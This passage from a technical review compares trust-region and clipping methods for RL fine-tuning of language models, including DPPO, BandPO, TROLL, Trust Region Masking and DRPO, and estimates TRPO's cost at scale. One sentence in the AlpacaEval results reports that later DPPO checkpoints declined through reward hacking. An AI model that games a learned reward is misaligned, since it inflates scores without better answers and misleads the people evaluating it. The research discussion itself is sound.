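Total variation is half the average of $|\rho-1|$, so if $|\rho-1|$ stays below $\epsilon$ across a large batch, the average total variation stays below $\epsilon/2$. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this fact to explain PPO's clip range in *Simple Policy Optimization*. But PPO tests each sampled token separately instead of computing the average, and most positions in a batch have only one sample. Qi and colleagues therefore call the ratio a single-sample estimate of total variation, and argue that it is too noisy for a vocabulary as large as a language model's.

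They give two tokens as an example:

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Inside a clip range of 0.2? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 |

PPO sets the rare token's gradient to zero well before this point if its advantage is positive, but continues to lower the common token's probability if its advantage is negative, even though that probability has already changed nineteen times as much as the rare token's.

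The rare token also shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion to make room for it, so that the total variation is 0.0099. On average, one draw in 10,000 picks the rare token and gives an estimate of 49.5, even though total variation can't exceed 1. Every other draw gives about 0.005, half the true value. The estimates average out to the true value only over many draws.

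Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give the general formula:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(|\rho-1|\big)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(a)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}-\big(2D_{\text{TV}}\big)^2.$$

Dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ makes the variance very large when an unlikely token gains probability. In the example, the standard deviation of $|\rho-1|$ is about fifty times its mean. Taken together, unlikely tokens come up often. Those with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the tokens that Yao and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

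A ratio can also be close to 1 when the policy has moved a long way. Suppose the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while a second token's falls from 0.3 to almost zero and a third's rises by the same amount. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, but the total variation is about 0.3 and the KL divergence has no upper limit. Xie and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem showing that this can happen for any policy with three or more actions. They treat it as an extreme case because it concerns a single data point, while training uses whole batches.

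### Does clipping hold back rare tokens?

Qi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and removing the clip range only for tokens that the old policy gave a probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster. In the ordinary GRPO run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15.

Removing only the upper end of the range for unlikely tokens, which takes DAPO's change to its extreme, kept the policy's choices varied but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower end made early learning much faster, but the policy's choices later lost their variety and the reward dropped. Learning was fast and stable only when both ends were removed. The comparison uses a small model and covers only training reward, but it supports the claim that PPO's rule is too strict for unlikely tokens.

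The list of most-clipped tokens is weaker evidence. In a separate run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the fifty tokens that GRPO clipped most often included "Wait", "Since", digits and mathematical symbols, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that clipping blocks important reasoning steps. But the list ranks tokens by raw count and also includes "the" and punctuation, so it doesn't show that clipping affects reasoning words more often than their frequency would predict.

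### DPPO: a mask based on probability moved

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method Qi and colleagues propose, keeps the form of PPO's gradient and changes only the test in the mask:

$$m_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $D_t$ estimates the divergence between the old and new policies at that position. The condition $A_t(\rho_t-1)>0$ means the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours. As in PPO, the rule always allows an update that would move the probability back toward its old value.

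Computing $D_t$ exactly requires storing the old policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, so an 8,000-token answer would need about 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes per probability, so DPPO uses one of two approximations instead.

The binary version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation is simply

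$$D_t=\big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big|,$$

which needs no more information than PPO already has. With $p$ for the old probability of the sampled token and $q$ for the new one, the binary KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The top-K version keeps the 20 most likely tokens, adds the sampled one if it isn't among them, and merges the rest into a single outcome.

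Merging tokens hides any probability that moves between them, so both versions can understate the true divergence but never overstate it. The top-K version misses little. In an RLHF run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The binary version can miss much more. In the large update of the three-token example, the true total variation is 0.70. The binary estimate is 0.70 if the sample is token C, but only 0.25 if it is token B. When the sampled token stays at 0.5 and two others exchange probability, the binary estimate is zero and PPO's ratio is 1, so neither shows the change.

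#### What each rule allows

The table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move before each rule cuts its gradient, for two of the thresholds used with DPPO.

| Old probability | PPO, clip range 0.2 | DPPO, total variation 0.15 | DPPO, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
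| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Both DPPO rules are far looser than PPO for rare tokens, somewhat looser for tokens of middling probability, and tighter for very common ones, though the tightening depends on the threshold. In four of their five large experiments, Qi and colleagues set the total-variation threshold to 0.2, not 0.15. At 0.2, DPPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the same shift they use to show that PPO is too lenient. A PPO clip range of 0.2 would block every fall in probability that this setting blocks, since 20% of a probability is never more than 0.2. The gains of the total-variation version in those four experiments must therefore come almost entirely from allowing larger changes in probability, especially for rare tokens. The KL version, by contrast, restrains common tokens more than PPO does.

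### DPPO's results

The five large experiments trained Qwen3 models on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, averaging over 32 answers per problem. Four used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and the fifth used Qwen3-8B-Base. The baselines were CISPO and GRPO with DAPO's raised upper clip limit. Training took four or eight gradient steps per batch.

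DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five runs. CISPO collapsed completely in one of the mixture-of-experts runs, and GRPO collapsed in another. Many teams stabilise mixture-of-experts models with router replay, which records the subnetworks that handled each token during sampling and uses the same ones in training. DPPO without router replay beat both baselines that used it, and adding router replay improved DPPO further.

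The top-K approximation performed about as well as the binary one, so the divergence that the binary estimate misses did not seem to matter in these runs. In a separate test, DPPO beat GRPO with several upper clip limits at all total-variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15. On smaller models, DPPO also learned faster than ratio clipping in most of the tests on abstract puzzles, Sudoku and a model from outside the Qwen family.

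#### Tests with a learned reward

Two further experiments are more directly relevant to RLHF. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It on the UltraFeedback prompts and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers. In both experiments, DPPO raised the reward much faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value.

To check whether the higher reward meant better answers, they also tested a Qwen3-4B model trained on UltraFeedback with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests:

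| | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

These scores come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints scored worse on AlpacaEval, a decline that Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A better limit on each update thus did not prevent over-optimisation, and faster training may cause it sooner.

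The comparison also doesn't show why DPPO did better. At step 150 its reward was already 51, against 37 for GRPO. If answer quality depends mainly on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues found for PPO, DPPO may have done better only because its policy had moved further. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference model would show whether this is the reason.

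### BandPO: the same rule from another direction

In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept PPO's clipped objective but let the clip range depend on the token's probability under the old policy. They asked how far one token's ratio can move while the whole distribution stays within a given divergence of the old one.

The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, but the problem reduces to one unknown. The cheapest way to raise one token's probability is to scale all the others down by the same factor, so the sampled token's ratio $r$ determines the entire distribution. With old probability $p$, the limits for total variation are

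$$1-\frac{\delta}{p}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\frac{\delta}{p},$$

or 0 and $1/p$ where those are stricter. At $\delta=0.15$, a token with probability 0.01 can reach a ratio of 16. Since $|\rho-1|\le\delta/p$ is the same condition as $|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}|\le\delta$, this is DPPO's binary rule written as a clip range. For KL divergence there is no such formula, and BandPO finds the two limits by repeatedly halving an interval. The equation it solves sets DPPO's binary KL divergence equal to the threshold. Both teams also settled on a KL threshold of 0.05.

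This gives a useful second test of the rule on other models. *BandPO* also includes a version that keeps the looser limits for rare tokens but widens the limits for common tokens to match DAPO's range. Comparing the versions separates the two halves of the argument. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three mathematics competitions:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with DAPO's range | Looser for rare tokens only | Full BandPO |
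|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

On the two smaller models, the gain came from tighter limits on common tokens, and giving rare tokens more freedom than DAPO's clipping range allows added almost nothing. On the two larger models, most of the gain came from that extra freedom. Both parts of the argument therefore have some support, but the differences are small (0.2 to 2.2 points) and reported without error bars.

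The training records show a clearer change. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO cut the gradient of about as many tokens as ordinary clipping did, but almost none of them were rare tokens whose probability was being kept from rising. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, settled at about 0.2 with BandPO, compared with 0.02 with ordinary clipping.

The numerical search adds some computation, though a precomputed table could replace the search. BandPO also concedes that using one threshold for every token is a compromise, since a routine word and a turning point in an argument probably need different limits.

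### TROLL: projecting the distribution

A mask can only keep or drop a token's gradient. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, instead replace the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies the limit. If $\tilde\pi$ is the model's current output at some position, TROLL solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\epsilon.$$

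The set of allowed distributions is a ball around the old policy, measured in KL divergence. The limit here takes the average under the new distribution, whereas TRPO takes it under the old one. If $\tilde\pi$ is already inside the ball, it stays as it is. Otherwise the solution is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\eta/(\eta+1)}\;\tilde\pi(a)^{1/(\eta+1)},$$

a weighted average of the two sets of log-probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The only unknown is the number $\eta\ge 0$, which sets how far to pull the distribution back. It comes from the dual problem, a reformulation of the constrained problem in which $\eta$ is the price of breaking the limit. Because the dual is a convex problem in a single variable, a few rounds of narrowing an interval solve it, and the software can handle all positions in parallel.

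In the three-token example, the large update would change the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Its divergence, measured in TROLL's direction, is 1.15. With a limit of 0.05, the solution has $\eta\approx4.2$, which puts 81% of the weight on the old log-probabilities, and the projected distribution is about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. Token C's probability rises by 0.13 instead of 0.70.

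TROLL then replaces the model's probabilities in the surrogate objective with the projected ones. The optimiser differentiates through the projection, including through $\eta$, which depends on the model's output, so tokens at the limit still contribute gradients.

The projection doesn't change the model itself, so the model's raw output can still lie outside the ball after the optimiser's step, and that output generates the next batch. Becker and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)$, that pulls the raw output towards its projection. TROLL thus enforces the limit exactly in the training loss, but the penalty only encourages the policy to stay within it.

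#### Keeping a few tokens

To save memory, TROLL stores only the most likely tokens at each position, stopping when they cover 99.999% of the probability or their number reaches 64. Five to ten tokens are usually enough. It always includes the sampled token and gives every discarded token a tiny default probability. With Qwen3's settings, Becker and colleagues estimate that the resulting error in the KL divergence is about a hundredth of the limit. Keeping at most 16 tokens made training worse, and keeping 256 required more resources without improving the results.

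The extra memory and time depend on the size of the vocabulary, not the network, so their share of the total falls as models grow. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the projection added no significant running time.

#### Reported gains

Becker and colleagues swapped clipping for TROLL under five ways of estimating or normalising advantages. For Qwen3-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Held-out DAPO problems, clipping | Held-out DAPO problems, TROLL | Other mathematics tests, clipping | Other mathematics tests, TROLL |
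|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

TROLL's gain over clipping is large for PPO and REINFORCE++. For GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO, the gain nearly disappears on problems from other sources. The zero scores for GSPO with clipping look more like a failed run than a fair comparison, since Khatri and colleagues got strong results from GSPO despite occasional divergence. On programming problems, TROLL raised the success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points across the Qwen3 models.

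TROLL projected about as many tokens as clipping affected, so its advantage doesn't come from restraining more of them. It also kept working with larger batches, which contain older samples, while clipping got worse. The gain seems to come from how TROLL treats tokens that reach the limit, but these results don't separate the effect of keeping the gradient from the effect of using a KL-based test.

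These experiments used only dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, whose training and sampling probabilities can differ sharply, are left for future work.

### Trust Region Masking: dropping whole answers

DPPO, BandPO and TROLL all treat each token separately. Li and colleagues, whose bounds for long answers appeared in the discussion of TRPO, argue that token-by-token methods can't restore the theoretical guarantee. The guarantee requires the old and new policies to be close in every context, and deleting one token's term from the loss doesn't change either policy.

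Trust Region Masking therefore removes the whole answer from the gradient. It computes the KL divergence at every position, takes the maximum, the average or both, and removes the answer if either value exceeds its threshold. It uses exact KL divergences over the full vocabulary where the sampling software has stored them, and estimates from the sampled tokens otherwise.

Trust Region Masking also closes a gap in PPO's rule, which never clips a token with a negative advantage and a ratio above 1. A training-inference mismatch can push such a ratio to about 900 before any update, and Trust Region Masking would then drop the answer containing that token. DPPO's mask has the same gap as PPO's rule, because it too allows any update that moves a token back towards its old probability.

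#### What the masking guarantees

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's guarantee holds only if the two policies are within the threshold in every reachable context. In that case no answer breaks the threshold, so the mask removes nothing. Once some answers do break it, the guarantee no longer applies. A high acceptance rate doesn't restore the guarantee, because the few rejected answers may have very large ratios.

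They argue that the mask removes the answers that would add the most noise to the gradient, and that the share it rejects can be used to judge whether the condition is plausible. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%. They also derive a weaker guarantee that needs no condition on unseen contexts, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, a rejection rate of 30% lowers that improvement by 0.3 before any other error term is subtracted, which is more than a single update could plausibly gain.

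Rejecting whole answers also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the method rejects about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on mathematics and tested on AIME 2025. PPO's clipping led to a wider gap between the sampling and training software than plain importance weighting did. Masking by a maximum KL divergence of 0.05 kept training stable, and so did masking by an average of 0.001. Doubling either threshold alone led to failure, but the two doubled thresholds worked together. The maximum catches isolated outliers, while the average catches a small shift spread over many tokens.

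The working threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the per-token divergence in the worked example, where even the best bound exceeded the largest possible reward. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the stability seen in these runs, which is an empirical result.

### What the June 2026 study changes in DPPO

DPPO's mask switches abruptly. A token just inside the threshold has its full gradient, and a token just outside has none. Once outside, nothing in its own term pulls it back. Yao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on DPPO, replace the mask with a smooth penalty in a method they call Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO):

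$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,(\rho_t-1)^2\Big].$$

Its gradient is the ordinary one with each token's term multiplied by

$$w_t=1-\operatorname{sign}\big(A_t(\rho_t-1)\big)\,\frac{D_t}{\delta},$$

where $D_t$, as in DPPO's binary version, is the amount by which the sampled token's probability has changed.

With $\delta=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.5 has half its usual gradient strength when its new probability is 0.6. The gradient is zero at 0.7, and at 0.8 it points back towards 0.5 with half strength. DPPO would keep the full gradient up to 0.7 and set it to zero beyond that.

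The form of the penalty comes from Xie and colleagues, whose version lacks the factor $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The factor makes a large difference for rare tokens. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, a penalty on the ratio with $\epsilon=0.2$ multiplies the gradient by −494, while DRPO with $\delta=0.2$ multiplies it by 0.95.

Yao and colleagues also tried ordinary KL and total-variation penalties, which did worse, and they attribute this to the gradients. The penalties measure average divergence, but their effect on a single sampled token depends on its ratio, or only on the direction in which it has moved. Adding a divergence to the objective therefore doesn't ensure that updates depend on how much probability has moved.

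DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings tested, which covered models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and two kinds of low-precision arithmetic. Importance weighting with no limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy during training in three of the six. On Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

The case for DRPO over DPPO is weakened because the main comparison kept DPPO's threshold at 0.15. When Yao and colleagues tuned the threshold for training with 8-bit numbers, 0.6 worked best, and DPPO then performed about as well as DRPO. This result also limits the earlier finding that DPPO's threshold needs little tuning, which came from tests at one precision.

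Yao and colleagues also report $\delta=12.5$ for DRPO. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with this value the multiplier always lies between 0.92 and 1.08. It could never reach zero or reverse the gradient, and DRPO would be almost the same as the unlimited method. Yet the two behaved quite differently in several runs. The code may scale the penalty differently from the formula. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiments are evidence that the implementation works, but not that it works because of the smooth pull towards the boundary.

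### The weight on a rare token

A limit on divergence controls how much probability moves, but it doesn't control how noisy the gradient is. The token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 passes DPPO's test easily. When it appears in a batch, its ratio of 100 gives it 100 times the weight of a token whose probability hasn't changed. In the large experiments that support the divergence mask, Qi and colleagues also capped such weights by default as a second safeguard. They set the cap at 5, although a cap of 3 had made training less stable in their small-model tests.

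Cho and Xu (2026) argue in *Ordered Policy Optimization* that the surrogate becomes unreliable when extreme ratios are frequent enough to dominate the average, and that neither a single ratio nor a fixed range is enough to detect this. In a control problem with an exact solution, they construct an update for which most ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2, yet the estimate remains reliable. Their rival method therefore sorts the ratios in each small batch and sets target values for the largest and smallest, leaving the rest alone.

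They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, not on language models. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the variance of the ratio is always finite, unlike in some of the continuous problems their theory covers. The variance can still be large enough to matter, as in the rare-token example. No published test on text compares their rule with a divergence limit.

### Sizes, tasks and baselines

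The largest models in this line of work have 30 to 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active per token. The runs were also short. Yao and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model for 300 steps and their 35-billion-parameter model for 110, while Khatri and colleagues' longest CISPO run lasted 7,400 steps. A method that prevents collapse over 300 steps may not prevent it over thousands.

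Each team also ran its own baselines. Qi and colleagues saw CISPO collapse on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, while Khatri and colleagues trained a larger one stably with CISPO while computing the final layer at higher precision. The difference in precision could explain much of the contrast. DRPO and DPPO are the only divergence-based methods these papers compare with each other, so there is no evidence on whether TROLL's projection is worth its extra complexity over DPPO's one-line change to the mask.

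The range of tasks is also narrow. The main experiments for DPPO, TROLL, BandPO, Trust Region Masking and DRPO all include training on versions of the mathematics problems released with DAPO, where a program checks the final answer. Only DPPO's two experiments with a learned reward model test any of these methods under RLHF conditions.

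## What would a TRPO step cost on a large language model?

In 2015, Schulman, Levine and colleagues estimated that TRPO's conjugate-gradient step takes about as much computation as one extra gradient. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, called TRPO's memory and running time prohibitive for language models. They proposed Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), a less resource-intensive way to use curvature. Neither team ran TRPO on a language model, so both claims are based on calculations.

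The 2015 estimate depends on computing TRPO's ten Fisher-vector products on a subset of the data. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, so on the full batch the ten would take over 90% of the total. Schulman, Levine and colleagues used 10% of the data, which reduces the computation for all ten to about that of one gradient. They argued that the Fisher matrix only serves to measure distance, so a rough estimate of it does little harm to the step.

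Melo and colleagues count ten Fisher-vector products, each computed on the full batch, and add the forward passes of the line search. They mention subsampling only as a step that worsens the Fisher estimate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether 10% of the data is enough for a good estimate.

### Memory at 7 billion parameters

The full Fisher matrix of a model with 7 billion parameters has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. As 32-bit numbers, they would take up 196 million terabytes, which rules out any method that stores the matrix.

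Conjugate gradient needs only vectors with one entry per parameter, each taking 28 GB. Melo and colleagues count five: the gradient, the current solution, the residual (how far that solution is from solving the system), the search direction and the latest Fisher-vector product. Together they take 140 GB. TRPO doesn't need the two vectors of running averages that Adam keeps, which take 56 GB.

Adam must also store the gradient, so the comparable totals are 84 GB for Adam and 140 GB for TRPO. A careful TRPO implementation could save another 28 GB by starting the solver from zero, because the first residual then equals the gradient and can overwrite it. The line search needs a copy of the old parameters, but the solver has finished by then, so the copy can reuse the memory that held its working vectors.

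An extra 28 to 56 GB of memory is substantial but hardly prohibitive at this size. Melo and colleagues trained on four H100 processors, which would have 320 GB in total at 80 GB each. The five vectors, the 32-bit weights and a 16-bit working copy take up 182 GB, leaving 138 GB for everything else.

At 27 billion parameters, TRPO's five vectors take 540 GB, compared with 324 GB for Adam and its gradient. *LoGRA* (2026) describes training a model of that size for over 1,100 steps on a single eight-GPU machine that didn't have enough memory for ordinary Adam. TRPO would need more machines. *LoGRA* compresses the gradients and controls the size of each step with a predicted KL divergence, so it keeps TRPO's idea of a divergence budget without the conjugate-gradient solve.

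### Computation per update

A convenient unit is one gradient over the whole batch. A forward pass costs about a third of that. Suppose the line search tries three step lengths, each needing one forward pass:

| Update | Gradients | Fisher-vector products | Line search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, products on all the data | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| TRPO, products on 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PPO, four passes over the batch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
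| PPO, one pass over the batch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With subsampling, TRPO takes less compute than Ziegler and colleagues' PPO, which made four passes over each batch. It takes three times as much compute as the PPO in InstructGPT, which used each answer once.

The 2015 figure for the compute in a Fisher-vector product is a little low for a transformer. For each weight matrix, a gradient takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A Fisher-vector product needs those three plus two more to find how the outputs change when the parameters move in a given direction. This raises the TRPO total from 12 to 18.7, or from 3 to 3.7 with subsampling. The subsampled version still takes slightly less compute than four passes of PPO.

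The line search also has to compare full distributions over the vocabulary. With Qwen3's 151,936 tokens, the old policy's probabilities for 512 answers of 500 tokens take up 78 GB. An implementation could keep only the most likely tokens, as TROLL does, or run the old model again for each comparison, which adds forward passes.

Lee warns students that even with conjugate gradients, TRPO still takes substantial computation, which grows with the policy, the batch and the number of iterations. He also points out that TRPO takes one step per batch. That step can move the policy as far as the divergence limit allows, whereas each of PPO's steps is small. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives pseudocode that instead repeats the TRPO update on the same data for several epochs, using probability ratios to correct for the earlier steps. Each repetition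 needs a new conjugate-gradient solve.

### Time spent generating answers

A slow update matters less if training spends most of its time generating answers. Let $g$ be the share of an ordinary iteration's time spent on generation, and suppose the remaining time grows in proportion to the number of gradients $u$. The iteration then takes $g+(1-g)u$ times as long.

Melo and colleagues published timings for CAPO with one gradient step per batch. An average iteration lasted 136 seconds, of which generation took 55.5 and CAPO's own calculations took 4. Without CAPO, generation would account for 42% of the time. The table also shows a case where it accounts for 80%, as might happen with longer answers:

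| Share of time generating | PPO, one pass | PPO, four passes | TRPO, 10% of data | TRPO, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

These multiples are probably too high. Each batch in those experiments had 96 answers of at most 1,024 tokens. A gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁵ in all, which four H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 3 seconds. Work other than generation and CAPO took 76 seconds of the iteration. Most of that was presumably overhead, such as moving data and loading new weights into the sampling software, which TRPO would not have to repeat in full for every product. If only the arithmetic increased, TRPO would add about 5 seconds to the iteration with subsampling and 30 seconds without.

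The full-data version could therefore lengthen an iteration by about a fifth to more than sixfold, and only a measurement can narrow that range. For the subsampled version, even the pessimistic estimate is below that of four-pass PPO, which many teams have been willing to run.

### Attention kernels and models on many processors

Language models usually compute attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, with fused kernels. These programs avoid writing large intermediate results to memory and come with a hand-written backward pass. A Fisher-vector product also needs the forward derivative, which standard kernels often lack.

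One way around this is to use slower attention code for the products, which is tolerable if they cover only 10% of the data. Another is to write the missing derivative. A third is to run the model at two nearby parameter settings and subtract the outputs, but this is unreliable in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 keeps only two to three significant digits, so rounding can erase a small difference.

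The mathematics of a TRPO step stays the same when a model is split across processors. Each conjugate gradient iteration needs a few sums over all the parameters, which the processors can combine easily. Moving data between processors is the larger burden. In a common arrangement, each processor stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest, layer by layer, during every pass. A Fisher-vector product must also fetch the matching slices of the direction vector.

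Subsampling reduces this traffic only when the batch goes through the model in several pieces. With a hundred small pieces, using a tenth of the data means ten pieces and a tenth of the fetching. If the whole batch goes through at once, each product requires a full round of fetching even on a tenth of the data, so ten products require ten rounds. This is engineering overhead that a team could measure and reduce.

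### Estimating curvature from a few answers

The case for using 10% of the data comes from small networks. In the single-path Atari runs, each update used 100,000 simulation steps, so a tenth gave 10,000 states for 33,500 parameters, or about one state for every three parameters. Ten conjugate-gradient iterations were enough there, and more did not speed up learning.

A tenth of a 512-answer batch is about 51 answers. At 500 tokens each, they provide about 25,600 token positions, or one for every 270,000 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each position mainly carries information about its plausible next tokens, and there may be ten of these. If there are ten, the sample can measure curvature well in about 256,000 of the 7 billion directions in parameter space.

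In most other directions the estimated divergence is close to zero, regardless of the true divergence. TRPO takes longer steps where the estimated divergence is small, so it would move furthest in directions the sample missed. The gradient points partly in those directions, because it uses the 90% of answers that the Fisher estimate left out. If the step went too far when measured on the whole batch, the line search would shorten all of it, including the useful part.

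The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so the solver computes $s=(A+\lambda I)^{-1}g$. In the two-parameter example from the discussion of TRPO, $\lambda=1$ changes the direction from (0.25, 4) to (0.2, 0.8). At the same divergence, the predicted gain is 0.25, compared with 0.29 without damping and 0.14 for the plain gradient. Moderate damping keeps most of the benefit and prevents very large steps. With very large damping, the direction approaches that of the plain gradient, and the solve no longer improves on it.

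#### Fisher calculations on real language models

*Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to a test at scale. It studlies the Fisher matrices of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters using Lanczos iteration, a close relative of conjugate gradient that finds the directions of strongest curvature using only matrix-vector products. The results show that such calculations are possible on a model with 8 billion parameters.

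Lin and colleagues also tested how much the answer depends on the sample by estimating the smaller model's leading directions from two separate halves of the prompts. The two estimates had almost the same effect on token probabilities, with cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99. Their similarity in parameter space was lower, at 0.57 to 0.73, though random directions would have scored close to zero. The strongest curvature is therefore fairly easy to estimate. It was also 10 to 100 times larger than the typical value, and conjugate gradient handles a few such outliers quickly.

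For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they then computed a damped natural gradient at the start of training. Compared with the plain gradient at the same KL divergence, it removed 85% to 87% of the predicted growth in answer length and kept 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. If it had been computed from exact quantities, its predicted reward gain would have been at least as large as the plain gradient's. The shortfall may come from estimation error, which would support the worry about small samples.

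A step that is efficient in KL divergence can also slow down a change that training needs. On this model, the direction of strongest curvature controlled how long the model reasoned before answering. Moving the weights along that direction, without any reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 13.8 percentage points and made answers 4.2 times as long. The natural gradient reduces movement along directions of strong curvature. When Lin and colleagues reduced movement along the six leading directions during training, a mild reduction shortened answers with little loss of accuracy, but a strong one lowered accuracy substantially.

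### Cheaper approximations of the curvature

#### Kronecker factors

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, handles each layer separately. At one position, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $b$ arriving at its output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently. The layer's part of the Fisher matrix then splits into two small matrices, $S_{\text{in}}=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{E}[bb^\top]$, and the natural gradient for a weight gradient $G$ is

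$$S_{\text{out}}^{-1}\,G\,S_{\text{in}}^{-1}.$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its exact Fisher block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two factors that approximate it have 34 million in total. This method needs no iterative solve, and the software can update the factors' inverses every few steps.

ACKTR, a reinforcement learning method, replaces TRPO's conjugate gradient with K-FAC. According to Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization with Normalizing Flows Policy*, ACKTR is more stable than ordinary TRPO and performs better. Their evidence comes from control problems with small networks.

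Melo and colleagues reject K-FAC for language models because it uses too much memory. With the layer sizes of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the factors for the main layers would take about 70 GB in 32-bit numbers, and their inverses another 70 GB. The total equals the 140 GB that conjugate gradient needs, so K-FAC saves computation but not memory. The output layer needs separate treatment, since the factor for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens would take 92 GB.

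#### Rank-one inverses and rescaled answers

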